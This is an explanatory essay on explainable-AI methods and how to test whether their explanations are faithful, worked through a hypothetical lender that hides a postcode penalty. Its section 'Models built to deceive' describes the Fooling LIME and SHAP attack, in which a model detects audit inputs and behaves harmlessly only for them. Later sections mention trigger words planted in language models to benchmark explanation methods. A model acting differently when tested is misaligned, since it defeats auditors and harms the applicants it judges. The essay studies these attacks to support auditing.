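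When nobody can read a model, engineers can train a surrogate, a decision tree that imitates it. They train the tree on the model's decisions, not on whether applicants repaid. The simplest tree for the lender might be "Refuse anyone with a late payment and approve everyone else". This tree matches the model's decisions on Bob and his neighbour. But an applicant with an income of 70, a debt of 20 and one late payment scores 1.0, so the model approves her but the tree refuses her. A larger tree would make fewer such mistakes but be harder to read, so anyone who publishes a surrogate should also state how often it agrees with the model.

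Partial dependence shows the average effect of one feature. The software sets everybody's income to the same value, leaves the rest of their files alone, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other incomes:

PD(income) = (1/n) × Σ f(income, other features of applicant j),

where the sum runs over all n applicants. For the lender's score, this gives 0.04 × income − 1.4, which reaches 0 at an income of 35. Bob earns 40 and might take the plot to mean that he earns enough. For someone with his debt and late payment, however, the threshold is 57.5.

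This matters when choosing a method, because the 2021 guide by Liao and colleagues lists partial dependence plots under both How and What if. But in the bank of 112 questions in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) use partial dependence for changes in the average prediction and a plot of one case, like Bob's line, for changes in a single prediction. Their approach fits Bob's question better.

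### Answering with examples

To explain Bob's refusal, the software might show an earlier applicant with an income of 42, a debt of 31 and one late payment, whom the model also refused. To answer "Why not?", it might add an applicant with an income of 42, a debt of 30 and no late payments, whom the model approved. The loan officer can see from this pair that the late payment made the difference.

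Methods such as ProtoDash pick out prototypes, which are cases that represent a larger group well. The engineer has to decide what makes two cases similar, and the officer needs to know which group the examples represent. Past applicants whom the model refused show how the model behaves, while past borrowers who failed to repay are evidence about lending and would help the officer judge whether the refusal was sound.

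A similar case may also not be one that the model learned from. Paterakis and colleagues list a separate question about which training records most influenced a prediction. Influence methods answer it by estimating how the prediction would have changed without a given record in the training data. A few unusual records can strongly affect a model's weights, so the most influential record for Bob's refusal might belong to someone quite unlike him.

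### Data, Output and Performance: records and measurements

Where the weights in the lender's formula came from can't be calculated from the formula itself. Two lenders could arrive at identical formulas, one using 50,000 of its own customers' records and the other using 500 records it had bought. Answering questions about data therefore requires records kept when the formula was built. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division in turning the question bank into 11 functions for a chat system. One function returns the prediction, six return explanations of the model's behaviour, and four return information about its performance, data, design and output.

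The 2021 guide recommends standard documents for this information. Datasheets describe the training data, including its source, type and size, the groups it covers and its possible biases. Model cards describe the model, including its strengths and limits. IBM's FactSheets can cover both the data and the model. For Output questions, the loan officer should be able to learn from the document that a score such as Bob's −0.7 is not a probability.

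If the lender wanted to present its scores as probabilities, it would have to check them against outcomes. Among applicants with a stated 10% risk of default, about one in ten should default. A calibration curve plots this comparison for every level of risk.

Answering performance questions requires measurements on cases with known outcomes. Suppose the lender approved 900 people, of whom 800 were employees and 100 were self-employed. If 40 of the employees and 20 of the self-employed defaulted, the overall default rate is 6.7%, but the rate is 5% for employees and 20% for the self-employed. With only 100 self-employed borrowers, the true rate for people like them could reasonably be anywhere from about 12% to 28%, so the lender should publish that range as well.

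Somebody has to think of self-employment before making this comparison. Paterakis and colleagues describe tools that search for groups with high error rates, for example by fitting a decision tree to the model's mistakes. They also suggest applying feature attribution to the cases the model got wrong. Explanation algorithms can therefore help answer Performance questions, but only once someone knows which predictions were wrong.

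### The choices behind each answer

The table gives an answer for Bob in each category, along with the choices that could have changed it.

| Question | Method | Answer for Bob | Hidden choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | SHAP or LIME | SHAP gives income −0.4, debt −0.5, late payment −0.4 | Baseline; score or verdict; how to fill blanks; for LIME, the width of the neighbourhood and the number of features |
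| Why not | Counterfactual | With no late payment, the model would have approved him | Distance measure; how many features may change |
| How to be that | Counterfactual with limits | Raise income to 57.5 or cut debt to 16 | Distance measure; permitted changes |
| What if | Run the model again | An income of 55 gives −0.1, still a refusal | Whether other features change too |
| How to still be this | Anchors, or a search for the range | Any income below 57.5, with debt and late payment unchanged | Required precision; which altered cases to sample |
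| How | Weights, surrogate tree or partial dependence | Weights of 0.04, −0.05 and −0.8 | Size of the tree; whose files to average over |
| Data | Datasheet | Source, size and gaps of the training records | What to record, and who checks it |
| Output | Model card | A score with a cut-off of 0, not a probability | Which uses to describe |
| Performance | Error rates by group | 5% of employees and 20% of the self-employed defaulted | Which groups and which errors to count |

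Bob sees only the third column. In the examples above, changing the baseline moved debt from first place to last, and changing the distance measure made income the smallest change instead of the late payment. The lender should therefore record these settings with each answer and try more than one setting before giving anyone advice.

Research offers limited help in choosing settings such as the baseline or distance measure. *Position* (2026) used a language model to survey 617 machine-learning papers on explainability. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% contained a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. Without such a definition, it is hard to argue that a particular setting is right.

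### Which questions the available methods cover

A suitable method may exist but be missing from the software a team uses. Paterakis and colleagues checked which of their 112 questions a range of open-source and commercial tools could answer. Coverage was low even when they picked the best tool of each kind for each part of the work. Open-source explanation tools concentrated on the model's output and often covered little about data or quality. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to specialised tools. Three of the five researchers also work for JADBio, whose product is among those they rated. They have not yet tested their question bank with users.

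Shen and Huang's count shows which question categories language processing researchers had addressed by 2020. Feature attribution was by far the most common form of explanation, used in about 44% of the papers. The share of papers using a form that could answer a given question averaged 45% for Why and Why not together, 30% for How, about 16% for the three counterfactual categories, 2% for Performance, and under 1% for Output and Input.

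The counterfactual figure is generous because Shen and Huang credited feature attribution with answering three of the ten counterfactual questions, including what the system would predict if a feature changed. Someone who knew Bob's attribution for income and how far his income was below the average could work out the weight of 0.04 and then the effect of a raise, but only because the lender's model is linear. Without the credit for attribution, the average for the ten questions drops to about 2%.

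There seems to be no newer count against the question bank itself, but *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) groups later work by method. A language model labelled 2,009 papers on explaining language systems, and a manual check of 100 found more than 90% of the labels correct. Within language-processing research, feature attribution fell from about 45% of papers in 2017 to 30% in 2024, while explanations in which a system justifies its own output in words rose from about 10% to 25%. Counterfactual methods remained rare, at 3% to 4% of papers from 2023 and 2024.

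Coverage is a weaker measure than it was in 2020 because language models can now reply in fluent prose to any question in the bank, including those that no earlier method addressed. A new count by question would probably show few gaps, even if the answers were poor.

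## Testing whether an answer is true of the model

Anyone who can run a model on inputs they choose can check what the lender says about it. Suppose the lender's model contains an undisclosed rule that takes 2 points off the score of anyone living in certain postcodes. The rule applies to 50 of 1,000 applicants and changes the decision from approval to refusal for 40 of them. The other 10 either already had a negative score or score high enough to be approved despite the deduction.

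One of the 40 is Ann, who has the same figures as the average approved applicant: an income of 60, a debt of 20 and no late payments. The lender's formula gives her 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4, which would mean approval, but the model gives her −0.6, which means refusal. Bob lives elsewhere, so the answers he got about his own file are still correct.

Suppose also that the lender explains its model with a surrogate, which is the formula without the postcode rule. The surrogate gives the same verdict as the model for 960 of the 1,000 applicants, or 96%, and the lender might publish that figure in good faith. But the surrogate agrees with the model on only 10 of the 50 applicants in the affected postcodes, compared with all 950 applicants elsewhere.

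### A test for each type of question

| Question | Test | Result for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Change the features that the answer names, and then the ones it leaves out | Changing only Ann's postcode raises her score from −0.6 to 1.4 |
| Why not, How to be that | Run the file with the suggested change | For someone with Bob's figures in an affected postcode, the surrogate's advice is an income of 57.5, but the model then gives −2.0 |
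| What if | Run the altered file and compare | If Ann's debt were 30, the surrogate would give 0.9 and the model −1.1 |
| How to still be this | Sample files within the stated range | The range for Bob's neighbour fails in the affected postcodes |
| How | Measure agreement on cases that nobody used to fit the surrogate | 96% overall, 20% in the affected postcodes |
| Data | Compare the answer with the records | The model's input table has a postcode column that the datasheet omits |
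| Output | Compare the stated meaning with scores and verdicts | The cut-off is 0, as the lender stated |
| Performance | Measure again on fresh cases | The error rates cover only people who got loans, so they leave out the 40 |

Two common tests of Why answers come from research on text. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe them in a common notation. Let s(x) be the model's support for its verdict on a case x, and R the set of features that the explanation names. Then

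comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R),
sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the features that mattered should weaken the verdict, and low sufficiency, because those features alone should be enough to support it. For Ann, support for refusal is her score with the sign reversed, or 0.6. Giving her an ordinary postcode reduces this to −1.4, so an explanation that names her postcode has a comprehensiveness of 2.0. Keeping her postcode and replacing everything else with the average applicant's figures raises the support to 1.4, for a sufficiency of −0.8. The explanation therefore does well on both measures. An explanation that names her debt has a comprehensiveness of 0 if the tester substitutes the average debt, because she already owes that amount.

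A tester who changes only the features named in the lender's answer will not test the postcode, which the answer omits. The test should therefore cover every input the model receives, and the tester needs the full list from the engineers.

Counterfactual answers are easier to test because each one is a definite prediction. But a correct one may not reveal the model's rule. The model would approve Ann if her income rose to 75 or her debt fell to 8. She could follow this advice and get her loan without learning that her postcode had lowered her score by 2 points.

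An answer to "How to still be this" covers many files, so the tester has to sample them. If a share q of the files in the range breaks the stated rule, the chance that n random samples all miss the exceptions is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

Bob's neighbour was told that he would stay approved with any debt up to 32. If the tester also varies his postcode, in line with where applicants live, the model refuses him in 5% of the samples. The rule is then right 95% of the time, which is exactly the precision the Anchors method requires, so the software would accept it. At that refusal rate (q = 5%), a test of 20 samples would miss the refusals 36% of the time, and a test of 100 samples would miss them less than 1% of the time.

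Overall agreement is a weak test of a surrogate. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets several conditions for accepting a simple rule as an account of a model. The rule's accuracy must be within 3 percentage points of the model's, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, must be at least 0.8. The lender's surrogate could meet both conditions. If it approves 600 of the 1,000 applicants, and the model approves 560 of those 600 and no one else, kappa is 0.92. If half of the 40 disputed applicants would have repaid, the two are equally accurate. But the rule must also keep matching the model after an intervention that preserves only the parts the rule names. The lender could run a similar test by giving every applicant an affected postcode. The model would then refuse everyone with a formula score below 2, while the surrogate's decisions would stay the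 same.

Answers about data and performance need checks outside the model. An auditor can draw a sample of training records and compare their source, dates and columns with the datasheet. To check performance, the lender can compare its reported figures with new outcomes. It had reported that 20 of 100 self-employed borrowers defaulted. If 66 of the next 200 default, the rate has risen from 20% to 33%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a rise, so the lender should withdraw the old figure.

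### Checking that an explanation depends on the model

If someone scrambles a model, a faithful explanation of it should change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applies two tests based on this idea to saliency maps, which are heat maps marking the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a model. One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. The other used networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures.

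Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomized. The maps from Guided BackProp and its variants looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. Maps from another method, Integrated Gradients, still showed a recognizable bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values had stopped resembling the original almost immediately. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed that change.

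In response, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) argued that the results depend on how the tester randomizes the weights. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps of a vision model designed to be readable. Failing the test is much more informative than passing it. If the lender randomized its model's weights and refitted the surrogate, the explanations would change, so the surrogate would pass even though it would still leave out the postcode.

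### How deletion tests can mislead

A deletion test, like SHAP, needs a substitute value for each feature it removes. Setting Ann's debt to 0 raises her score to 0.4 and gets her approved, so debt looks like a reason for the refusal. Setting it to the average of 20 changes nothing.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used deletion to rank more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. They tried several replacements for the deleted pixels, including black, average values, random noise and shuffled pixels, and the ranking changed with the replacement. They also proved that the best method for a linear model depends on the replacement. Methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value do best when the tester replaces features with zero, while methods that use the weights alone do best when the tester adds random noise. A developer could therefore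 choose a replacement that makes a favourite method win.

Insertion, the reverse test, starts with a blank picture and puts the most important pixels back first. Its rankings were more stable, but 80% of the score came from pictures quite unlike those the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues found that none of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the picture realistic. They designed a replacement for each model that improved this trade-off but did not remove it.

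Unrealistic inputs are a problem because nobody trained the model to handle them. If a lender's test file combines an income of 0 with a debt of 200, the output may be poor evidence of how the model treats real applicants. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises attempts to fix this. The ROAR test retrains the model after removing the features, so that gaps in the data are no longer unfamiliar. ROAD fills the gaps with estimated values instead, because its developers found that the shape of a gap can reveal the right label. But retraining produces a different model, which may use other features to get the same information. If the lender retrained without postcodes, the new model might infer where people live from the branch they applied to. Its output would barely change, so the postcode would look unimportant even if the original model relied on it.

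A deletion score can also depend on the model's starting score. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) therefore compares only cases in which the system detected the pedestrian with similar strength before deletion. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) avoids deletion tests because they use unrealistic inputs and because a dishonest developer can exploit them.

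Features that act together cause another difficulty, which Shanklin and colleagues illustrate with American credit refusals. US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, with an approved reference profile as the baseline. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems:

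- A short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together.
- Missed payments add 3.
- Recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

Shapley values give the short credit history and the heavy credit use 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries instead. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed problems. If the credit use figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

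Testing one feature at a time would find this, but it fails in other cases. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or a court judgment, and an applicant has both. Removing either one alone doesn't change the refusal, so neither seems to matter. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy scores badly on comprehensiveness but well on sufficiency.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third called infidelity, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the use of the explanation should decide which test to apply, because a list of features can be read as several different claims about the model. Since a refused applicant wants to know where the application fell short, they favour comparing that application with one close to the approval threshold. Their argument is convincing, but it leaves a lender some freedom to choose a flattering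 test. It would be safer to settle on the test, and the reasons for it, before anyone sees the results.

### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods often disagree about the same prediction, so running several may not remove the need to choose between them. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the prediction. Almost all thought the scores that different methods gave to features were not comparable.

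The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

|top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k.

For Bob, LIME puts his late payment first and SHAP puts his debt first, so agreement is 0 when k is 1. It is 1 when k is 3, because there are only three features. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked the importance of regions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

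Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched intuition. The explanation that better matches intuition is more plausible, but it may not be more faithful to the model. Of the 14 participants who met disagreements in their own work, half resolved them with personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve them. Only two suggested measuring something such as fidelity.

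Whether two explanation methods agree doesn't show whether either is right. LIME and SHAP disagree about Bob, and both are right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree about them, so a developer can adjust how much the methods disagree. A lender could use this kind of training to get matching explanations without anyone testing whether they were true.

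### What researchers have proved about attribution

Some failures follow from the mathematics of attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the features' contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when the model's output is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get on its own.

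Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide between two possibilities, for example whether a higher income would raise or lower Bob's score. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of recognising each possibility when it holds, in the worst case. For models as flexible as neural networks, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

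Suppose a model uses only income, gives Bob a score of −0.7 and gives applicants 0.6 on average. SHAP then assigns his income −1.3, the difference between his score and the average. This value is the same whether the score rises or falls with income around Bob's level. If it falls, a small pay rise would lower his score.

This result covers the worst case, and it doesn't apply to linear models such as the lender's original formula. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if the model was sensitive to a feature and which way to change that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

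*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar weakness inside a language model. The researchers altered 116 internal features and measured the effects. In the simpler of their two set-ups, SHAP's ranking of the features by importance had a correlation of 0.26 with the measured effects, but the directions it assigned to those effects had a correlation close to zero with the measured directions.

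*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution fails even for some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and suggests scoring groups of features together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose that salary and rent carry nearly the same information about loan applicants. Two equally accurate models may rely on different ones, so a faithful ranking can change whenever the lender retrains. A stable ranking will be wrong about one of the models, and a ranking that leaves the two features tied is not complete.

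Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. They also calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose the question is whether the output changes by at least ε when a feature moves by up to δ, and the output can never change faster than L times the feature. The chance of finding such a change in n random runs is at least

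1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each run has a 40% chance of finding the change, so five runs have a 92% chance of finding it at least once. Checking ten features together takes about 20,000 runs. The guarantee also requires a limit on how steeply the output can change. The lender's score breaks this limit by dropping by 2 at a postcode boundary, so a tester has to try every postcode.

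### Models built to deceive

Running the model many times assumes that it treats test files and real files alike. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that do not. The altered files that LIME and SHAP rely on tend to look different from real data. The researchers trained a detector to recognise the difference and combined it with two other models:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise.

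Here f based its decisions only on race or gender, while ψ used only harmless features. Real people got discriminatory decisions from f, but the explanation software mostly received outputs from ψ.

They tested the attack on records of 6,172 American defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. Against LIME, it made a harmless feature rank as the most important for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. Against SHAP, it did so for 84% of defendants, 100% of communities and 85% of loan applicants. The SHAP figures fell to 67% for defendants and 71% for communities when ψ used two features.

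When the target was SHAP, the combined model made the same decision as f for only 75% to 91% of the test cases, because the detector misclassified some real files as artificial. It matched f every time when the target was LIME. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor who ran both might have noticed a disagreement. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against these attacks.

A lender could hide its postcode rule in the same way, by switching it off for any file that looks artificial. The auditor could then change Ann's postcode, alter her income a hundred times and find nothing except an unexplained approval. But a discriminatory model has to discriminate against real applicants, so its past decisions still contain evidence. The auditor would find that, among applicants with formula scores between 0 and 2, the model refused all 40 in the affected postcodes and nobody elsewhere.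 Access to the model alone would not reveal this, so the auditor needs the lender's full decision records.

### Testing the methods on planted rules

Most of these tests have no known right answer to compare with. Researchers can supply one by building a known rule into a model and checking whether an explanation method finds it. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of small models made for this purpose, like the unit tests that programmers use on software. One model adds up weighted features, another has features that cancel each other out, and others follow logical rules.

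Every method did well on the weighted sum. On the model with conflicting features, the average squared error was 0.055 for a method that samples Shapley values and 0.470 for Kernel SHAP. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so the estimation probably accounts for much of the gap. The benchmark also exposed a fault in a popular software library, whose default version of DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on a model where the right settings gave 0.

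For text, Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. In the version that gave this response most reliably, removing words one at a time assigned all of the attribution to the trigger. Sampled Shapley values assigned it 67%, LIME 37%, Kernel SHAP 14% and Integrated Gradients 4%. In the less reliable version, no method assigned it more than 8%.

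The lower scores may come partly from the model. A planted rule provides a right answer only if the model follows it, and *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) checks this first. Its smallest model followed planted rules in only 33.7% of cases, compared with 96.5% for the largest. The benchmark then scored explanations only where the model had followed the rule. Without this check, some explanation methods would be marked down for failing to find rules that the model wasn't following.

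*Pando* (2026) trains decision trees into the weights of language models that read files with ten named fields. If the rules were in the prompt, a method could simply read them. The paper then measures whether an investigating agent can predict the model's decisions on new files. This test is demanding and avoids arguments about how to divide credit between features. The paper accepts that these rules are less realistic than what models learn by themselves, but argues that a method that fails on these simple cases is unlikely to succeed on harder ones.

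A method that finds a simple planted rule may still miss a complicated learned one. A planted rule also doesn't determine the right attribution when features interact. Lee and colleagues calculated their reference attributions by setting inputs to a baseline, usually 0, so their scores favour methods that define importance in a similar way.

A lender can use the same idea to check its own procedures. Before an audit, an engineer could add a rule like the postcode penalty to a copy of the model without telling the people who run the explanation software. If they don't find it, the lender has little reason to believe they would find a similar rule in the original model.

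### Post-hoc explanations or readable models

Slack and colleagues report Cynthia Rudin's argument that post-hoc explanations are unreliable because they may not be faithful and show correlations instead of the model's computation. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends models that people can read directly. If the lender used a short formula or a small decision tree, the postcode penalty would appear in the model itself, so people could find it without running experiments or relying on a surrogate that might leave it out.

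A lender that wants to use a complex model should first show that it is more accurate than a readable one. The usual argument for complex models is that they are often more accurate, as Krishna and colleagues note in explaining why post-hoc methods exist, but their own experiments give little support for this in lending. On the German loan data, logistic regression, which weights and adds up features much like the lender's formula, was right 74% of the time, compared with 75% for a random forest, 70% for a neural network and 69% for another complex model. On the defendants' records, logistic regression and the neural network were both right 84% of the time. These were only two small datasets, and the researchers were not trying to find the most accurate model.

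A formula over single pixels or words would not work for photographs or text, and much of the work on readable models has concentrated on data in tables. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) is a recent example. The people who need an explanation may also have no say in the choice of model. The hospital team had to explain a neural network that others had chosen, and an auditor has to examine whatever model the lender uses.

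Post-hoc answers are useful in such cases if people treat them as leads to check. SHAP, run honestly on the lender's model with the average approved applicant as the baseline, would give Ann's postcode −2.0 and her other features 0. An engineer could confirm this in seconds by changing the postcode. A wrong lead wastes some time but does little harm if somebody tests it before telling Ann.

Slack and colleagues cite research showing that bias can be hard to detect even in a completely transparent model, because features are correlated. For example, a formula that omits postcode might include the branch where someone applied, and a reader might not realise that the branch indicates the applicant's neighbourhood. On balance, lenders and others who use tabular data to decide on people's applications should start with a readable model, and use post-hoc explanations where they have shown that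 a readable model performs clearly worse.

### What a question bank can expose

Some questions in the 2020 bank would help an auditor find the postcode rule. The most useful may be the question in the Why not category that asks why two cases got different predictions. The auditor could compare Ann with an approved applicant who also has an income of 60, a debt of 20 and no late payments but lives in another postcode. The published formula cannot explain the different outcomes, so the model must either use something the lender has not disclosed or have changed between the two decisions. The auditor can conclude this without having thought of postcodes.

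An auditor can also use a question bank to find out what the lender can't answer, such as what data the model uses or for which groups it makes more mistakes. The auditor can find false answers only by testing them, and may miss them if the test uses too few cases. An auditor who checks the surrogate on 20 random applicants has a 44% chance of missing all 40 for whom it is wrong, since 0.96²⁰ = 0.44. Comparing the surrogate with the model on all 1,000 files and listing the disagreements would work much better, because the auditor would then see that all 40 have affected postcodes.

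Checking the answers against one another can't replace this. The lender's surrogate uses one formula to answer Why, What if and How to be that, so its answers will all agree, and Ann will get the same ones however often she asks. An auditor who found no contradictions in hundreds of answers would have learned that the formula is consistent, but not that the model follows it.

Any list of questions about the model will miss other failures. A rule that depends on a rare combination of inputs can stay hidden if nobody tries that combination, and a model built to deceive can pass every test that uses artificial files. Tests on the model also cannot show why somebody added the postcode rule or whether the 40 applicants would have repaid.

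## When a language model gives the answer

Bob is more likely to type "Why did you refuse me?" into a chat window on the lender's website and read a language model's reply than to see a table of attributions. If the lender's scoring model made the recommendation, the language model only has to run the explanation software and put the result into words. But if the lender had a language model make the recommendation from Bob's file, that model's explanation would be a self-explanation, a language model's own account of why it gave an output.

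The two paragraphs need different checks, even if their wording is identical. A tester can compare a relayed answer with the software's output and then test the software. A self-explanation has no such output, so the tester has to find out how the language model treats other files.

### From a typed question to a tool's answer

Suppose Bob types, "Would it help if I earned 55?" A chat system that relays answers from explanation software handles this in five steps:

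1. Recognition: it classifies the question, here as What if.
2. Tool choice: it picks the function that answers questions of this type.
3. Missing details: it works out whose file to use, which feature to change and what the new value is. If Bob hasn't said, it looks back through the conversation or asks him.
4. Computation: the function runs the lender's model on the altered file and returns a score of −0.1, still a refusal.
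5. Wording: the system turns the result into a sentence.

Only the computation involves the lender's model, and errors at any other step can spoil a correct result. The system could mistake Bob's question for a request for advice, or change his debt, rather than his income, to 55. It could also tell him that an income of 57.5 would be enough without adding that this holds only if his debt stays at 30.

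Early systems used a separate module for almost every step. TalkToModel (Slack et al., 2023) translated each question into a command in a fixed grammar. Engineers had to write a grammar for every new dataset and produce sample questions paired with commands. The system handled follow-up questions through special commands that referred to the previous command.

Nguyen and colleagues, who built SimXAI, show how this could fail. A user asked what a model would predict for a patient if the glucose level were 50, and then, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel left the glucose at 50, set the patient's body mass index to 105 and reported that the patient probably had diabetes. With the glucose at 105, as the user meant, the model predicted no diabetes. The only obvious sign of the error was the body mass index in the reply.

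XAgent, a system described by Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert in 2024, follows the 2020 bank closely and explains a model of German credit data. The researchers generated paraphrases of the bank's questions, had people score them, and trained a classifier to match whatever a user types to a question in the bank. When the classifier is unsure, the user sees the five closest questions and can pick one or rephrase. If someone asks how "this feature" affects the prediction, XAgent asks which feature they mean. It puts the explanation software's output into a template, then has the language model Llama-2 reword the result, with instructions not to add or omit anything. The researchers did not measure how often Llama-2 followed those instructions.

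For questions about terminology, XAgent instead lets Llama-2 answer from its own general knowledge, and the researchers write that they prefer an inaccurate answer to none. That may be acceptable when a user asks what accuracy means, but it would be a bad policy when a user asks why they were refused.

### SimXAI

SimXAI replaces the separate modules with one language model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters already trained to call software functions. The model receives the conversation so far and a description of what each available function does, what inputs it needs and what it returns. It then decides whether to call a function and which one, fills in the inputs and writes the reply. To cover a new type of question, a developer writes a new function and its description, without collecting example questions or training anything.

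SimXAI's 11 functions cover every category of the 2020 bank, but not every question. For example, no function compares two cases, so none can answer Bob's question about his neighbour. The function for "How to be that" questions accepts only a file, the outcome the person wants and the number of suggestions. If Bob adds that he can't earn more, the language model has nowhere to enter that fact, and the function may well suggest a higher income. A lender could fix both problems by adding functions or inputs, but would first have to notice them.

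SimXAI's design also lets the language model answer without calling a function if it determines that none is needed. If it wrongly skipped the call for Bob's question, he would get an account of why lenders usually refuse people, which could sound reasonable even though nobody had run the lender's model.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the language model chose the right function and whether it passed on the result correctly. They call the second measure response-to-tool faithfulness. "Relay accuracy" is a clearer name, because the measure doesn't assess whether the explanation is faithful to the model that made the prediction.

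| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right function, isolated questions | 462 questions | 86% |
| Right function, short conversations | 26 questions in 10 conversations | 88% |
| Right function, long conversations about text sentiment | 40 questions in 4 conversations | 92.5% |
| Right function, long conversations about heart rate | 31 questions in 4 conversations | 96% |
| Relay accuracy, sentiment and heart rate | 71 questions in all | 93.6% and 91.5% |

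The researchers suggest that the results improved in longer conversations because the context helps the model work out what the user wants. But another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the long conversations, and for some of them its instructions included the descriptions of the 11 functions. Questions written that way are probably easier to match than the ones Bob would type. Five members of the research group rated the conversations 3.75 out of 5 for realism. The 86% comes from far more questions, so it is the safer figure for a lender to plan with. Even that may be optimistic, because the score counts only the choice of function, and a system that called the What if function with the wrong income would still be marked correct.

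To measure relay accuracy, the researchers wrote the correct function output for each question by hand and judged whether it fully supported the reply. They approved more than 91% of the replies, though with 71 questions the true rate could reasonably be between about 84% and 97%. They also tried a language model as the judge, and it agreed with the human verdicts about 90% of the time. A judge that approved every reply would have agreed slightly more often. A lender that wants to automate the check needs to know how many of the bad replies the judge catches.

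### How the errors add up

Bob gets a sound answer only if the system chooses the right function and relays the result accurately. If the errors at these two steps are independent, the chance of both going right is about

0.86 × 0.92 ≈ 0.79.

The errors may not be independent, because a vague question could cause errors at both steps. The chance of no error at either step would be 0.86 if the errors overlapped as much as possible and 0.78 if they never coincided, so assuming independence makes only a modest difference. The number of questions matters more. If Bob asks five, the chance that all five are answered without an error at either step is 0.79⁵, or about 31%.

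The 0.79 chance of a correct answer doesn't account for errors in the explanation itself. The lender's surrogate matches the model's verdict for 96% of applicants, but for only 20% in the affected postcodes. If the surrogate supplied the answers to What if questions and was right equally often, the overall chance of a correct answer would fall from 0.79 to about 0.76. For people in those postcodes, such as Ann, it would fall to about 0.16. Better language models would raise the 0.79 but would not help Ann much, because even a model that relayed the surrogate's answers perfectly would pass on its mistakes.

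Nguyen and colleagues state several times that SimXAI assumes suitable explanation tools already exist, and that its evaluation does not test whether the tools' output is true of the model. A reply can match a tool's output exactly even if that output is incomplete or misleading.

Their experiment with users has the same limit. Thirty people recruited through Prolific used TalkToModel with its original interface and with SimXAI in its place, in random order. Both versions used the same explanation tools and the same diabetes model. With each version, participants answered nine multiple-choice questions, such as which feature mattered most for a patient or what the model would predict if a value rose.

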